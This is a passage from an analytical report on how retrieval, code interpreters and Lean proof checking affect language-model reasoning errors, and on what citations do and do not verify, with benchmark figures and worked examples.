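With n = 5, m = 3 and s = 0.9, the model succeeds 59% of the time alone and up to 81% with a method. The method helps when a exceeds 0.73. For a stronger model with s = 0.98, success can rise only from 90% to 96%, and a must exceed 0.94. The same passage can therefore help a weak model and hurt a strong one, unless the strong model is also better at rejecting methods that don't fit.

Such passages are hard to find because they may share few words with the problem. For the dice problem, the fast search returned a passage in which someone called Michael also rolls dice, but it is about the sum of two dice. The slower second stage found a passage on the joint probability of two throws, which is closer to what the model needs.

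In *ReasonIR*, Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a retriever for reasoning tasks. Ordinary retrievers learn mostly from short factual queries of about 20 tokens, whereas queries in BRIGHT, a test of retrieval for reasoning, average 194 tokens. So the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B read educational documents and write hard questions that each document would help to solve. For each question, the model also wrote a decoy document that looks relevant but doesn't help. Training then moved each question's vector towards the useful document's vector and away from the decoy's.

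On BRIGHT's original questions, this retriever scored 24.4 out of 100 for ranking useful documents highly, compared with 20.9 for the best of the others that Shao and colleagues tested. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU from 71.1% to 75.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA from 31.3% to 38.4%. The special training doesn't explain all of the GPQA gain, because Contriever, an older general-purpose retriever, raised the score to 36.4% with the same collection.

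Better search would probably bring further gains. Lyu and colleagues estimated an upper limit by taking 100 retrieved passages per question and keeping the three that most increased the model's probability of giving the right answer. With these passages, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 63.1% on MMLU Pro, higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama's 57.8% without retrieval. No real system could choose passages this way, because the selection uses the right answer, and some of the chosen passages may simply contain it.

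### Retrieving procedures

Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, stored methods directly instead of relying on ordinary documents to contain them. They took about 3 million worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and had another model, QwQ-32B, break each one into general subquestions. For each subquestion, QwQ-32B wrote a procedure of about 200 tokens with the original problem's numbers removed. One entry explains how to convert a number from base b to base 10: multiply each digit by b raised to the power of the digit's position, counting from zero on the right, then add the results. The collection has 32 million entries.

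For each new problem, the system starts the model's reasoning with a sentence about searching for a similar, more basic problem, and the model completes the sentence with a query. The system retrieves several procedures and has the model make separate attempts with each one. It then keeps the shorter attempts, on the theory that reasoning that wanders and backtracks is less likely to be right.

Choosing short attempts can raise scores even without retrieval, so the study includes a control that chooses short attempts without retrieval. The table gives average accuracy over six sets of maths, science and programming problems, with eight attempts per problem.

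| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | OpenThinker3-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 41.3% | 45.4% | 63.4% |
| Passages from CompactDS | 36.4% | 44.0% | 50.7% |
| Google results | 42.2% | 45.1% | 66.1% |
| Openings of worked solutions | 36.2% | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Short attempts only | 43.5% | 52.6% | 63.8% |
| Procedures and short attempts | 45.5% | 59.3% | 69.3% |

Procedures added 2.0, 6.7 and 5.5 points over the control. These gains are smaller than the headline result, a 19.5% relative improvement over no retrieval when the models made up to 30 attempts per problem. In that setting, the three models averaged 50.0% without retrieval, 54.9% with the control and 59.8% with procedures, so about half of the improvement came from extra attempts and selection.

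The form of the text seems to matter a great deal. The openings of worked solutions came from the same source as the procedures, yet they lowered every model's average. A full solution is long and tied to its own problem, so the model has to extract the general method before using it. QwQ-32B had already extracted that method in the procedures.

### Leaked questions

Retrieval can also appear to improve reasoning when the retrieved text contains the test questions and their answers. Well-known tests appear on many websites, and Lyu and colleagues measured the effect with Google Search. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.8% without retrieval and 46.4% with unfiltered search results. When the researchers removed every paragraph that shared a run of 13 words with the question, the score fell to 42.8%, which means more than half of the apparent gain came from leaks.

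CompactDS had a looser filter, which removed a paragraph only if more than 70% of its 13-word sequences overlapped with those of a question. This may partly explain why CompactDS seemed to beat Google by so much on MMLU Pro. Leaked questions are a less likely explanation for the gain on MATH. When Lyu and colleagues tested eight of their sources with and without the filter, filtering lowered the MMLU scores slightly but raised the MATH score.

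No such filter can catch a question that closely resembles a test question. One GPQA question is about the proportion of hydrogen atoms in the second excited state in the atmosphere of the star Sirius. CompactDS returned a similar question, with its solution, about the first excited state. Copying that method and changing a number could be enough to answer the test question. The retrieved document does supply an inference, and a student or engineer would find it useful. But the example is weaker evidence that retrieval helps with problems nobody has solved before.

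Wu and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, because their worked solutions cover the same fields as their tests. One result counts against simple copying, since procedures taken only from programming problems helped more than procedures taken only from maths problems, even on a maths exam. The researchers suggest that general habits, such as breaking a problem into cases and checking constraints, carry over between the fields.

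### Missing facts in reasoning tests

Another possibility is that these tests require more factual knowledge than their reputation suggests. One MMLU Pro question asks which of several tasks hash tables, which store data for quick lookup, do not handle efficiently. The answer is finding all records within a range of values. One retrieved passage states that hash tables are a poor choice for range searches, so a fact from the text can settle what looks like a reasoning question.

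Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of help more directly. They had GPT-5.2 read each test problem and write either a short paragraph of relevant facts or a short description of how to approach such problems, without giving the answer or doing any calculation. They then added one of the two to the input of six other models. The table shows the gains for two of these models on GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of GPQA, and on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

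| Gain (points) | Facts | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA Diamond | 22.3 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B reasoning version, GPQA Diamond | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B reasoning version, AIME | 9.6 | 16.7 |

Facts alone raised Llama's GPQA score by 22 points, so much of that test's difficulty for a small model appears to come from missing knowledge. The last row is the best evidence that methods matter apart from facts, because AIME problems depend less on obscure facts, though the exam has only 30 problems.

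Averaged over three tests, all six models scored higher with procedures than with facts, but only by 0.8 to 3.3 points. The "factual" paragraphs also contained more reasoning than the comparison suggests, because GPT-5.2 had already decided which theorem was relevant, which is often the hardest step in a problem.

Unlike Gu and colleagues, neither Lyu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues looked separately at problems for which the model already knew every fact. Their results show that documents can improve performance on reasoning tests. Some of the gain probably comes from inferences the documents supply, but without that separate analysis this isn't certain.

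### Do the gains disappear in stronger models?

If retrieval only made up for a model's weaknesses, its benefits should shrink as models improve, and measured in points they often do. The last column of this table, calculated from Lyu and colleagues' scores, gives the gain as a share of the errors the model made closed-book.

| Model | Test | Closed-book | With CompactDS | Gain (points) | Net errors removed |
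|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU Pro | 39.8% | 53.1% | 13.3 | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU Pro | 57.8% | 65.4% | 7.6 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 46.9% | 55.9% | 9.0 | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH | 72.3% | 77.0% | 4.7 | 17% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 2.2 | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA Diamond | 58.1% | 63.1% | 5.0 | 12% |

With retrieval, the larger Llama gained about half as many points on MATH as the smaller one, but it also had about half as many errors to fix, so retrieval removed about the same share of errors from each. On this measure, the gain in points shrinks mostly because models are getting closer to a perfect score.

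GPQA is an exception. With CompactDS, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 2 points in physics and about 5 each in biology and chemistry. Wu and colleagues found a larger drop, of about 13 points on average, when they gave Qwen3-32B passages from the same collection. They also tested QwQ-32B and two smaller reasoning models with CompactDS, and in many cases scores rose little or fell, although Lyu and colleagues had reported gains for QwQ-32B. The two groups used different test sets and settings, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

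The kind of text that helps may also differ for stronger models. Procedures raised Qwen3-32B's average by 5.5 points over the control, a larger gain than the weakest of the three models made. But in Wu and colleagues' experiment with paragraphs written by GPT-5.2, QwQ-32B gained the least, at 1.9 points from facts and 2.8 from procedures. Even Qwen3-32B is far behind the leading models of late 2026, which might use a retrieved method better but will also need one less often.

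### Harm from length

Retrieved text can impair reasoning in at least three ways: it lengthens the input, adds material that competes with the evidence, and can lead the model to abandon an approach that would have worked. Researchers have isolated the effect of length most clearly.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took problems that models can usually solve, split each into evidence and a question, and inserted filler between the two. The filler was at first essays by Paul Graham. To check that the model could still find the evidence, they separately asked it to recite the evidence and question word for word.

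With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as well as with short inputs, but its accuracy on these problems fell by 24.2%. The drop was steeper on a simple task in which the model is given the values of 50 variables and has to add three of them. With inputs of only about 7,000 tokens, its accuracy fell by roughly three fifths, while its recitation score fell by 8%.

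The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues tried three controls:

- They replaced the essays with blank space, which carries no content.
- They masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it at all. Only the distance between evidence and question then differed from the short version.
- They moved the evidence to just before the question, so that the two were no longer far apart.

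Accuracy still fell in each case. In one example with 25,000 spaces, the model has to find x₃, given that x₁ = 100, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 46. It writes that x₂ equals 100, but then states that it cannot find x₃ because it does not have the value of x₂. This is a reasoning error by the definition used here, because the model had already written down the premise it needed.

The effect varies among stronger models. With blank filler, GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 points on GSM8K but no more than about 2 on MMLU, while a Gemini model gained 6 to 9 points on GSM8K. With 30,000 blank tokens, Claude 3.5 fell 67.6 points on MMLU, to 14.6%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form rather than reasoning badly. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may handle long inputs better.

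Du and colleagues propose a simple remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then receives a new, short prompt containing only that evidence and the question. This improved GPT-4o's results by up to 4% on RULER, a test of long inputs. Diehl and Lim's method for multi-hop questions works similarly, giving the model the original paragraphs in a new call. Both methods shorten the input and also remove distractions, so their success doesn't show whether the length or the distractions caused the errors.

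Reasoning also lengthens the input, because the model's own working becomes part of it. *RecaLLM* (2026) reports that models retrieve less accurately from their input after they have reasoned. A mistake late in a long solution may therefore be a reading error, even if the model could have quoted the evidence correctly at the start. This is a reason to have the model copy out the evidence before it reasons.

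### Harm from distraction and interference

Distracting text can lower scores even when the input is short. BehnamGhader and colleagues gave Flan-T5 all the statements it needed, then added irrelevant ones on the same topic, up to 25 statements in total. Its score dropped by 8.7%. Each statement is a single sentence, so length is an unlikely cause. In DeR², distractors also lowered models' scores, by 11.7 points on average.

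Lyu and colleagues found that accuracy on GPQA and MATH fell sharply when they gave Llama 3.1 8B more than ten passages, because the model began to return blank answers. Someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the extra text had damaged the model's reasoning. Placing the most relevant passages at the beginning and end of the list, a common remedy for long inputs, didn't help.

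Interference occurs when retrieved text displaces something the model would have got right alone. In the count of musical instruments, for example, the neighbours' votes replaced a correct 11 with 10. Interference is harder to prove when whole passages are added to the input. It could explain the losses in Wu and colleagues' pilot study. The models received only three passages, totalling fewer than 800 words, so length is an unlikely cause. Position wasn't the cause either, because the paragraphs by GPT-5.2 went in the same place and usually helped. That leaves the content of the passages, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether it distracted the models or led them to adopt the wrong method.

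An experiment could distinguish the three causes by taking problems that a model solves closed-book and adding different texts of equal length. If the model fails with blank filler, length is the cause. If it fails only with a passage on the same topic, the content is the cause, and the model's working should show whether it lost track of the problem or switched to a method from the passage.

Each cause needs a different repair. A shorter input fixes the first, and a reranker that drops weak passages should reduce the second. Interference requires some protection against passages that are relevant but wrong for the problem. Wu and colleagues' system provides a crude form of protection by never putting two procedures in the same attempt. A bad procedure then affects only the attempts that use it, and the system can discard those if they run long.

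## Code interpreters and proof checkers

A retrieved document can show a model a method, but the model still has to do the reasoning. Tools can take over part of that work. A code interpreter carries out calculations, and a proof checker checks that each step follows from the ones before. The model must still choose what to calculate, although a fast computer can make that choice matter less by trying every case.

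Arithmetic mistakes count as reasoning errors here, so an interpreter that prevents them is a counterexample to the claim that grounding leaves reasoning errors untouched. How much this counterexample matters depends on how many reasoning errors are arithmetic mistakes.

### Running code and simulating it

Models often solve more problems when they can run code. One possible reason is that the computer calculates reliably. Another is that writing a program makes the model set the problem out more precisely. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two on 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting and finding the shortest path through a network. Six models, among them GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, tackled 1,113 problems in three ways:

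- They reasoned in words, with code forbidden.
- They wrote a Python program and then worked out in words what it would return.
- A computer ran that same program.

The models were right 17.2% of the time when they reasoned in words, 17.4% when they wrote programs and simulated running them, and 48.8% when Python ran the programs. Almost all of the 31.6-point gain over reasoning in words therefore came from running the code.

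A short formula shows where the gain comes from. Let c be the share of programs that return the right answer when run. Let e be how often the model's simulation of a correct program goes wrong, and r how often the model reaches the right answer despite a faulty program. Then

gain from running the code = c × e − (1 − c) × r

The first term was 33.1 points and the second was 1.6. With c at 48.8%, that makes e 68% and r 3%. So even when a model had written a correct program, it misjudged the output about two times in three. These models often had a sound plan but failed to carry it out, and an interpreter can fix that kind of reasoning error.

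About half of the answers were still wrong when Python ran the code. Of the programs that failed, 70% ran normally and returned a wrong answer, while the rest had syntax errors, crashed or took too long. An interpreter can't correct a program that computes the wrong thing. However, some of these programs may have returned correct results in a form that the scoring didn't accept. On ten of the 40 tasks, no model got a single problem right by any method, and the ten appear to include sorting, which Python does with one command.

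### Scores with and without an interpreter

Tong and colleagues also gave 350 of the problems to two stronger models. One of them, GPT-5.4, scored 42.6% when reasoning in words, 41.4% when simulating code and 54.0% when running it. The interpreter added 11 points instead of 32, because a model that calculates better by itself has less to gain from one.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 seem different, but they are too incomplete to show whether code helped. The model scored 52.7% when reasoning in words, 73.4% when simulating code and 77.5% when running it, which would mean that writing a program helped a great deal and running it helped little. However, these percentages cover 330, 158 and 138 problems, apparently because the scoring excluded unreadable answers. If all the missing answers count as wrong, the scores become 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, and reasoning in words comes out best.

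Competition mathematics provides a cleaner comparison. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialized in mathematics. The only tool was a Python interpreter.

| Test | Without code | With code | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 75.0% | 78.8% | 3.8 |
| AMC 2023 (middle and high school) | 45.2% | 59.3% | 14.1 |
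| AIME 2024 (strong high-school students) | 8.1% | 25.8% | 17.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.0% | 18.8% | 13.8 |
| OlymMATH (olympiad level) | 3.4% | 18.4% | 15.0 |
| Average | 27.3% | 40.2% | 12.9 |

The model gained most on the harder tests, where one might expect ideas to matter more than arithmetic. This is partly because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can sometimes find it by trying cases, without the insight the problem was meant to test.

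Bai and colleagues also looked at when code helps, and found that geometry improved least of the four problem types they compared. Code that crashed sometimes led to a right answer, because the failure made the model reconsider, whereas code that ran but contained a logical mistake could lower accuracy.

A model can still learn to choose what to calculate. Bai and colleagues trained a related 7-billion-parameter model by letting it run code as it reasoned and giving it a reward of 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. It averaged 52.4% on the same five tests. The interpreter was no better than before, so the improvement over the other model's 40.2% must come from the model, although the two models differ in more than this training.

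### Tool-induced myopia

A reward based on the final answer is the same whether the model proved the answer or found it by a lucky search. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, argue that interpreters make this problem worse. They call it "tool-induced myopia" when a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. Such a model tests many cases instead of proving a general claim, or stops as soon as the code returns a plausible number. The term doesn't cover using code for an exact calculation inside a full derivation.

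To look for this failure, the researchers needed problems where code helps but is not enough. GPT-5 picked 1,679 such problems from several collections of competition mathematics. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 40 of its decisions, and both agreed with about three quarters of them. The team then tested seven models on 1,000 of the problems, with and without the Python interpreter that each model's developer provides, and kept the rest for training.

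Besides accuracy, the study measures reasoning in three ways, using only solutions with correct answers. GPT-5 compared the solutions written with and without the tool and chose the one with fewer errors. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps scored each solution step by step. The table omits the missing-step measure, and all its figures are percentages.

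| Model | Right, no tool | Right, with tool | GPT-5 preferred the tool version | Step score, no tool | Step score, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 | 88.6 | 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 | 73.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 | 57.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
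| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 | 77.9 | 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 76.7 | 71.1 |

With the tool, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, but the average share of missing steps also rose, from 46.2% to 48.8%. GPT-5 also labelled the errors in the solutions. Taken at face value, its labels show that the interpreter reduced algebra and arithmetic mistakes but, in nearly all the models, increased logic errors, unsupported assumptions and bad strategies. The share of solutions with no error fell.

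The results for individual models don't fit that account very well. Most of the gain in accuracy came from o4-mini (19.3 points) and Claude Opus 4 (12.5), while the other five models gained 1.3 points on average. GPT-5 preferred the tool-using solutions for only these two models, narrowly for o4-mini and clearly for Claude. Claude also ran code on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model, so its solutions should have suffered most if heavy tool use damages reasoning.

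The step scores fell by 20 points, but the step scorer is unreliable for strong models. Without tools, it rated GPT-4.1 mini at 93.0 and GPT-5 at 57.5, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that such scorers perform poorly on long and complex reasoning.

Scoring only the right answers creates another difficulty, because a model with a tool solves problems it would otherwise fail. o4-mini solved 451 problems without the tool and 644 with it, and its share of missing steps rose from 45.5% to 47.6%. If the tool changed nothing about its solutions to the first 451, and its solutions to the 193 new problems lacked 52.5% of the reference steps, the new problems would account for the whole rise. They can't explain every case, though, because GPT-4.1 mini's share of missing steps rose from 45.7% to 49.9% while its accuracy fell slightly.

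The study also found that the gap in reasoning tended to widen as a model called the tool more often. Harder problems probably prompt more calls, so this correlation doesn't show that the calls widen the gap.

The same model, GPT-5, chose the problems, compared the solutions, counted the missing steps and labelled the errors. Any bias it has against solutions with code would push several of the measures in the same direction. The researchers also read the ten most suspicious correct answers from each model, which scored poorly on all three measures, and found myopia in 38 of 70 (54.3%). So the failure is real, but even among these solutions almost half didn't show it.

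### Is a shorter argument a worse one?

In one example the researchers did classify as myopia, the task is to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash found one set by algebra, then ran a script that tried all 15 ways of pairing the numbers for many starting values. The script returned three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6. Gemini concluded that the search "strongly suggests" there are no others.

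The answer is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the script tried only finitely many starting values. One inequality would have closed the gap. If the numbers start at n, the two products on the left add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), and the product on the right is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). A solution therefore needs

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20, or (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0

so n can't exceed 6. The script had already checked those six values, and together with this line its output is a complete proof. It would be shorter than a proof that works through every pairing by hand, and no less valid.

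Another of the study's problems has a short solution that needs no computation. A "lame king" can move to any neighbouring cell of a 7 × 7 grid except within its own column. It starts in the top-left corner, and the question is how many cells it can visit without repeating one. Every move takes it to a neighbouring column, so it alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns contain 21 cells, so it can visit at most 22 in the odd columns, or 43 in total. It can reach 43 by zigzagging down columns 1 and 2, up columns 3 and 4, and down columns 5 and 6, then stepping into column 7. A program could easily find such a path, but it would have to search an enormous number of paths to show that none is longer.

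Length is therefore a bad measure of reasoning. It is better to check whether the written steps and the program's output together establish the conclusion. Counting missing reference steps can't show this, because a missing step may be a gap in the reasoning or may belong to a route the model didn't take. Even without tools, solutions with correct answers lacked 46% of the reference steps on average.

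How much a gap matters also depends on what the user wants. The three sets are enough for some users, but anyone who wants to build on the claim that there are no others also needs the inequality.

### Prompting and retraining

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first added a one-sentence instruction after each problem to treat code results as hints and derive the solution mathematically. The second trained the model further on pairs of solutions with the same results, so that it learned to prefer solutions written under that instruction to copies that GPT-4.1 had rewritten to rely heavily on tool outputs.

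| GPT-4.1 | Right answers | Reference steps missing | Preferred to the plain tool version | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6% |
| Plain tool version | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9% |
| Tool and prompt | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| Tool and retraining | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

The paper describes the prompt as improving the win rate from 45.6% to 52.7%, but these figures come from different comparisons. The first is the plain tool version against the model with no tool, and the second is the prompted version against the plain tool version. An even result in the second would be 50%, so the prompt helped only a little, and the prompted version gave 19 fewer right answers per 1,000.

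Retraining worked better than the other remedy. GPT-5 preferred the retrained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, they contained more of the reference steps, and accuracy didn't fall. But both remedies had a lower step score than the plain tool version. The training pairs also taught the model to show less reliance on code, so some of GPT-5's preference may reflect how the solutions look.

Other work suggests that using an interpreter well involves plenty of reasoning. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that, among models using an interpreter, the stronger ones more often check intermediate results, revise failed attempts and work backwards from the goal. Adding examples of this behaviour to the training data raised accuracy for two of three models and lowered it for the third, Qwen3-8B. Developers therefore seem able to reduce myopia through training, without removing the tool. All seven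 models in the myopia study are from 2025 or earlier, so its figures may not apply well to the models of late 2026.

### How a proof checker rejects a step

Unlike an interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives, Lean accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it.

For whole numbers, the step from a × b = a × c to b = c is invalid, because a could be 0 while b is 1 and c is 2. The step looks like ordinary cancelling, and a model could easily write it in the middle of a long argument. A program that tries every value from 1 to 100 for each letter will run a million cases without finding an exception.

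Lean's rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that a × b = a × c and a proof that a is greater than 0. If the model supplies only the equation, Lean reports an error at that line but doesn't provide the repair. The model must then prove that a is positive, handle the case a = 0 separately or drop the claim.

Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently. The chance of a flawless proof is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With a proof checker such as Lean, the model can retry each step until Lean accepts it, which takes an average of 50/0.9, or about 56, attempts in total. In a real proof, a valid step can still lead nowhere, but the checker catches invalid steps before the model builds on them. Lean rejects any proof that doesn't establish its formal statement, whereas Kong and colleagues showed that models are much weaker checkers.

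A proof checker such as Lean grounds a model's inferences, because it checks each step of a proof rather than only supplying premises. The model may make as many bad inferences in its drafts as before, but a proof that Lean accepts contains none of them.

Machine-checked proofs are useful to mathematicians because no researcher can personally check every result they depend on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck". Until recently, translating a proof into Lean was too laborious for most papers. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that mathematicians can now verify their own papers with the help of a leading AI model. AxiomProver, a system from the company Axiom, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and looks for a proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*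 (2026) reports that it has produced complete, machine-checked proofs of open research problems in roughly 24 hours.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Some manuscripts came with Lean code and others with only a written proof, so the release is a rare chance to compare checked and unchecked work by the same model.

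The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes including repaired proofs, corrected statements and an updated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up.

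A wrong sign is a small reasoning error. Supplying a missing fact from a document could not have prevented it, but a proof checker would have caught it. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts included Lean code.

By itself, the lack of Lean code in all three flawed manuscripts is weak evidence for the value of checking. If errors struck manuscripts at random, three flawed ones would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time (0.55³). But the same sign error caused all three to fail, so they are closer to one case than three, which raises the chance to 55%. The way a checker works is a much better reason to trust the checked proofs. OpenAI also distinguishes these from the unchecked ones, warning in the notes to its release that "some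 of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

Lean code attached to a paper doesn't always cover the paper's main claim. According to Xena, of the 290 theorems in the release that have code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, an impressive result, but the conjecture itself still depends on the written proof.

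In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that there are none. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but the checked theorem doesn't cover that.

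### What checking leaves to people

People still have to guard against specification risk, the risk that a formal statement doesn't mean what was intended. Xena gives an example in which two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

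People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. For example, if an error in a definition means that no object has a certain property, a theorem about all objects with that property is trivially true.

Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The post argues that the proof's success is the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable, because most random mistakes in such a precise statement would make it false and therefore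 unprovable, as with Fermat, but it is less reassuring about mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

People also need to confirm that the proof is complete. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets a file compile with a step unproved, and everything built on that step then depends on an unproved claim. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists "sorry" among the things to look for, along with added axioms and commands that hand part of the checking to other software. A simple search finds most of these. Running the check can be harder. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long when the company asked the Xena post's author to look at it. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the check needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

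Most questions outside mathematics have no formal statement to check. Take the question of when Alder's revenue will overtake Birch's. If Alder keeps growing at 16% a year and Birch at 13%, Alder passes Birch after t years, where

478 × 1.16ᵗ = 1,424 × 1.13ᵗ

An interpreter instantly returns an answer of about 42 years, and a proof checker could confirm that 41 years are too few and 42 are enough. Neither tool can test whether the two companies will keep growing at those rates for four decades. The answer depends on that assumption, which anyone who knows how companies grow would reject.

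## What a citation shows and what it does not

For questions that a proof checker can't settle, people mostly have to rely on citations. Suppose an assistant reports that Alder's revenue was $478 million last year, cites a source and draws a conclusion from the figure. Five things should then hold:

| What should hold | How it can fail | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The model cites page 212 of an annual report that has 180 pages | Look it up |
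| The source supports the claim | The model reads a news story that gives revenue as "nearly half a billion dollars" and adds the exact figure from memory | Read the source |
| The claim is true | The annual report has a misprint, $487 million, and the model copies it | Compare an independent source |
| The model used the source | The model remembers $478 million from training and attaches the annual report afterwards | Change the figure in the source and see whether the answer changes |
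| The conclusion follows | From the correct revenues of both companies, the model concludes that Alder is taking Birch's customers | Check the argument |

When a cited page is invented, two other failures follow, because a page that doesn't exist can't support a claim or influence an answer. Each of the four failures other than inventing a page can occur alone.

A citation check normally tests only whether the source exists and supports the claim. It therefore misses the misprint, which causes a factual error, and the conclusion about Birch's customers, which is a reasoning error. It can also reject a correct answer, because a true claim may have an invented reference or none at all.

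### Invented references and real ones

*HalluHard* checks whether a cited source exists and, separately, whether it supports the claim. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in coding. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The instructions require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

Outside coding, a judge built on GPT-5 mini extracts individual claims, searches for the cited source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the content. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators for 97% of the references and 88% of the content.

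In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. It cited the right paper with the right details, but that paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. Someone who checked only that the reference was real would have missed the error.

With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with thinking fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. These averages mix two units, because the judge marks whole responses in coding, where it looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and individual claims in the other three fields. Across those three fields, the rate fell from 71% to 31% for Claude and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2. With search, Claude's rate in coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0% and GPT-5.2's rate in law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

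For research questions, *HalluHard* also gives the rate of wrong references. Subtracting that rate from the overall hallucination rate leaves the share of claims whose reference is real but does not support them.

| Share of claims, research questions | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented reference | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
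| Real reference that doesn't support the claim | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| Real reference that supports the claim | 24.7% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 70.4% |
| Unsupported, as a share of claims with a real reference | 66% | 49% | 74% | 24% |

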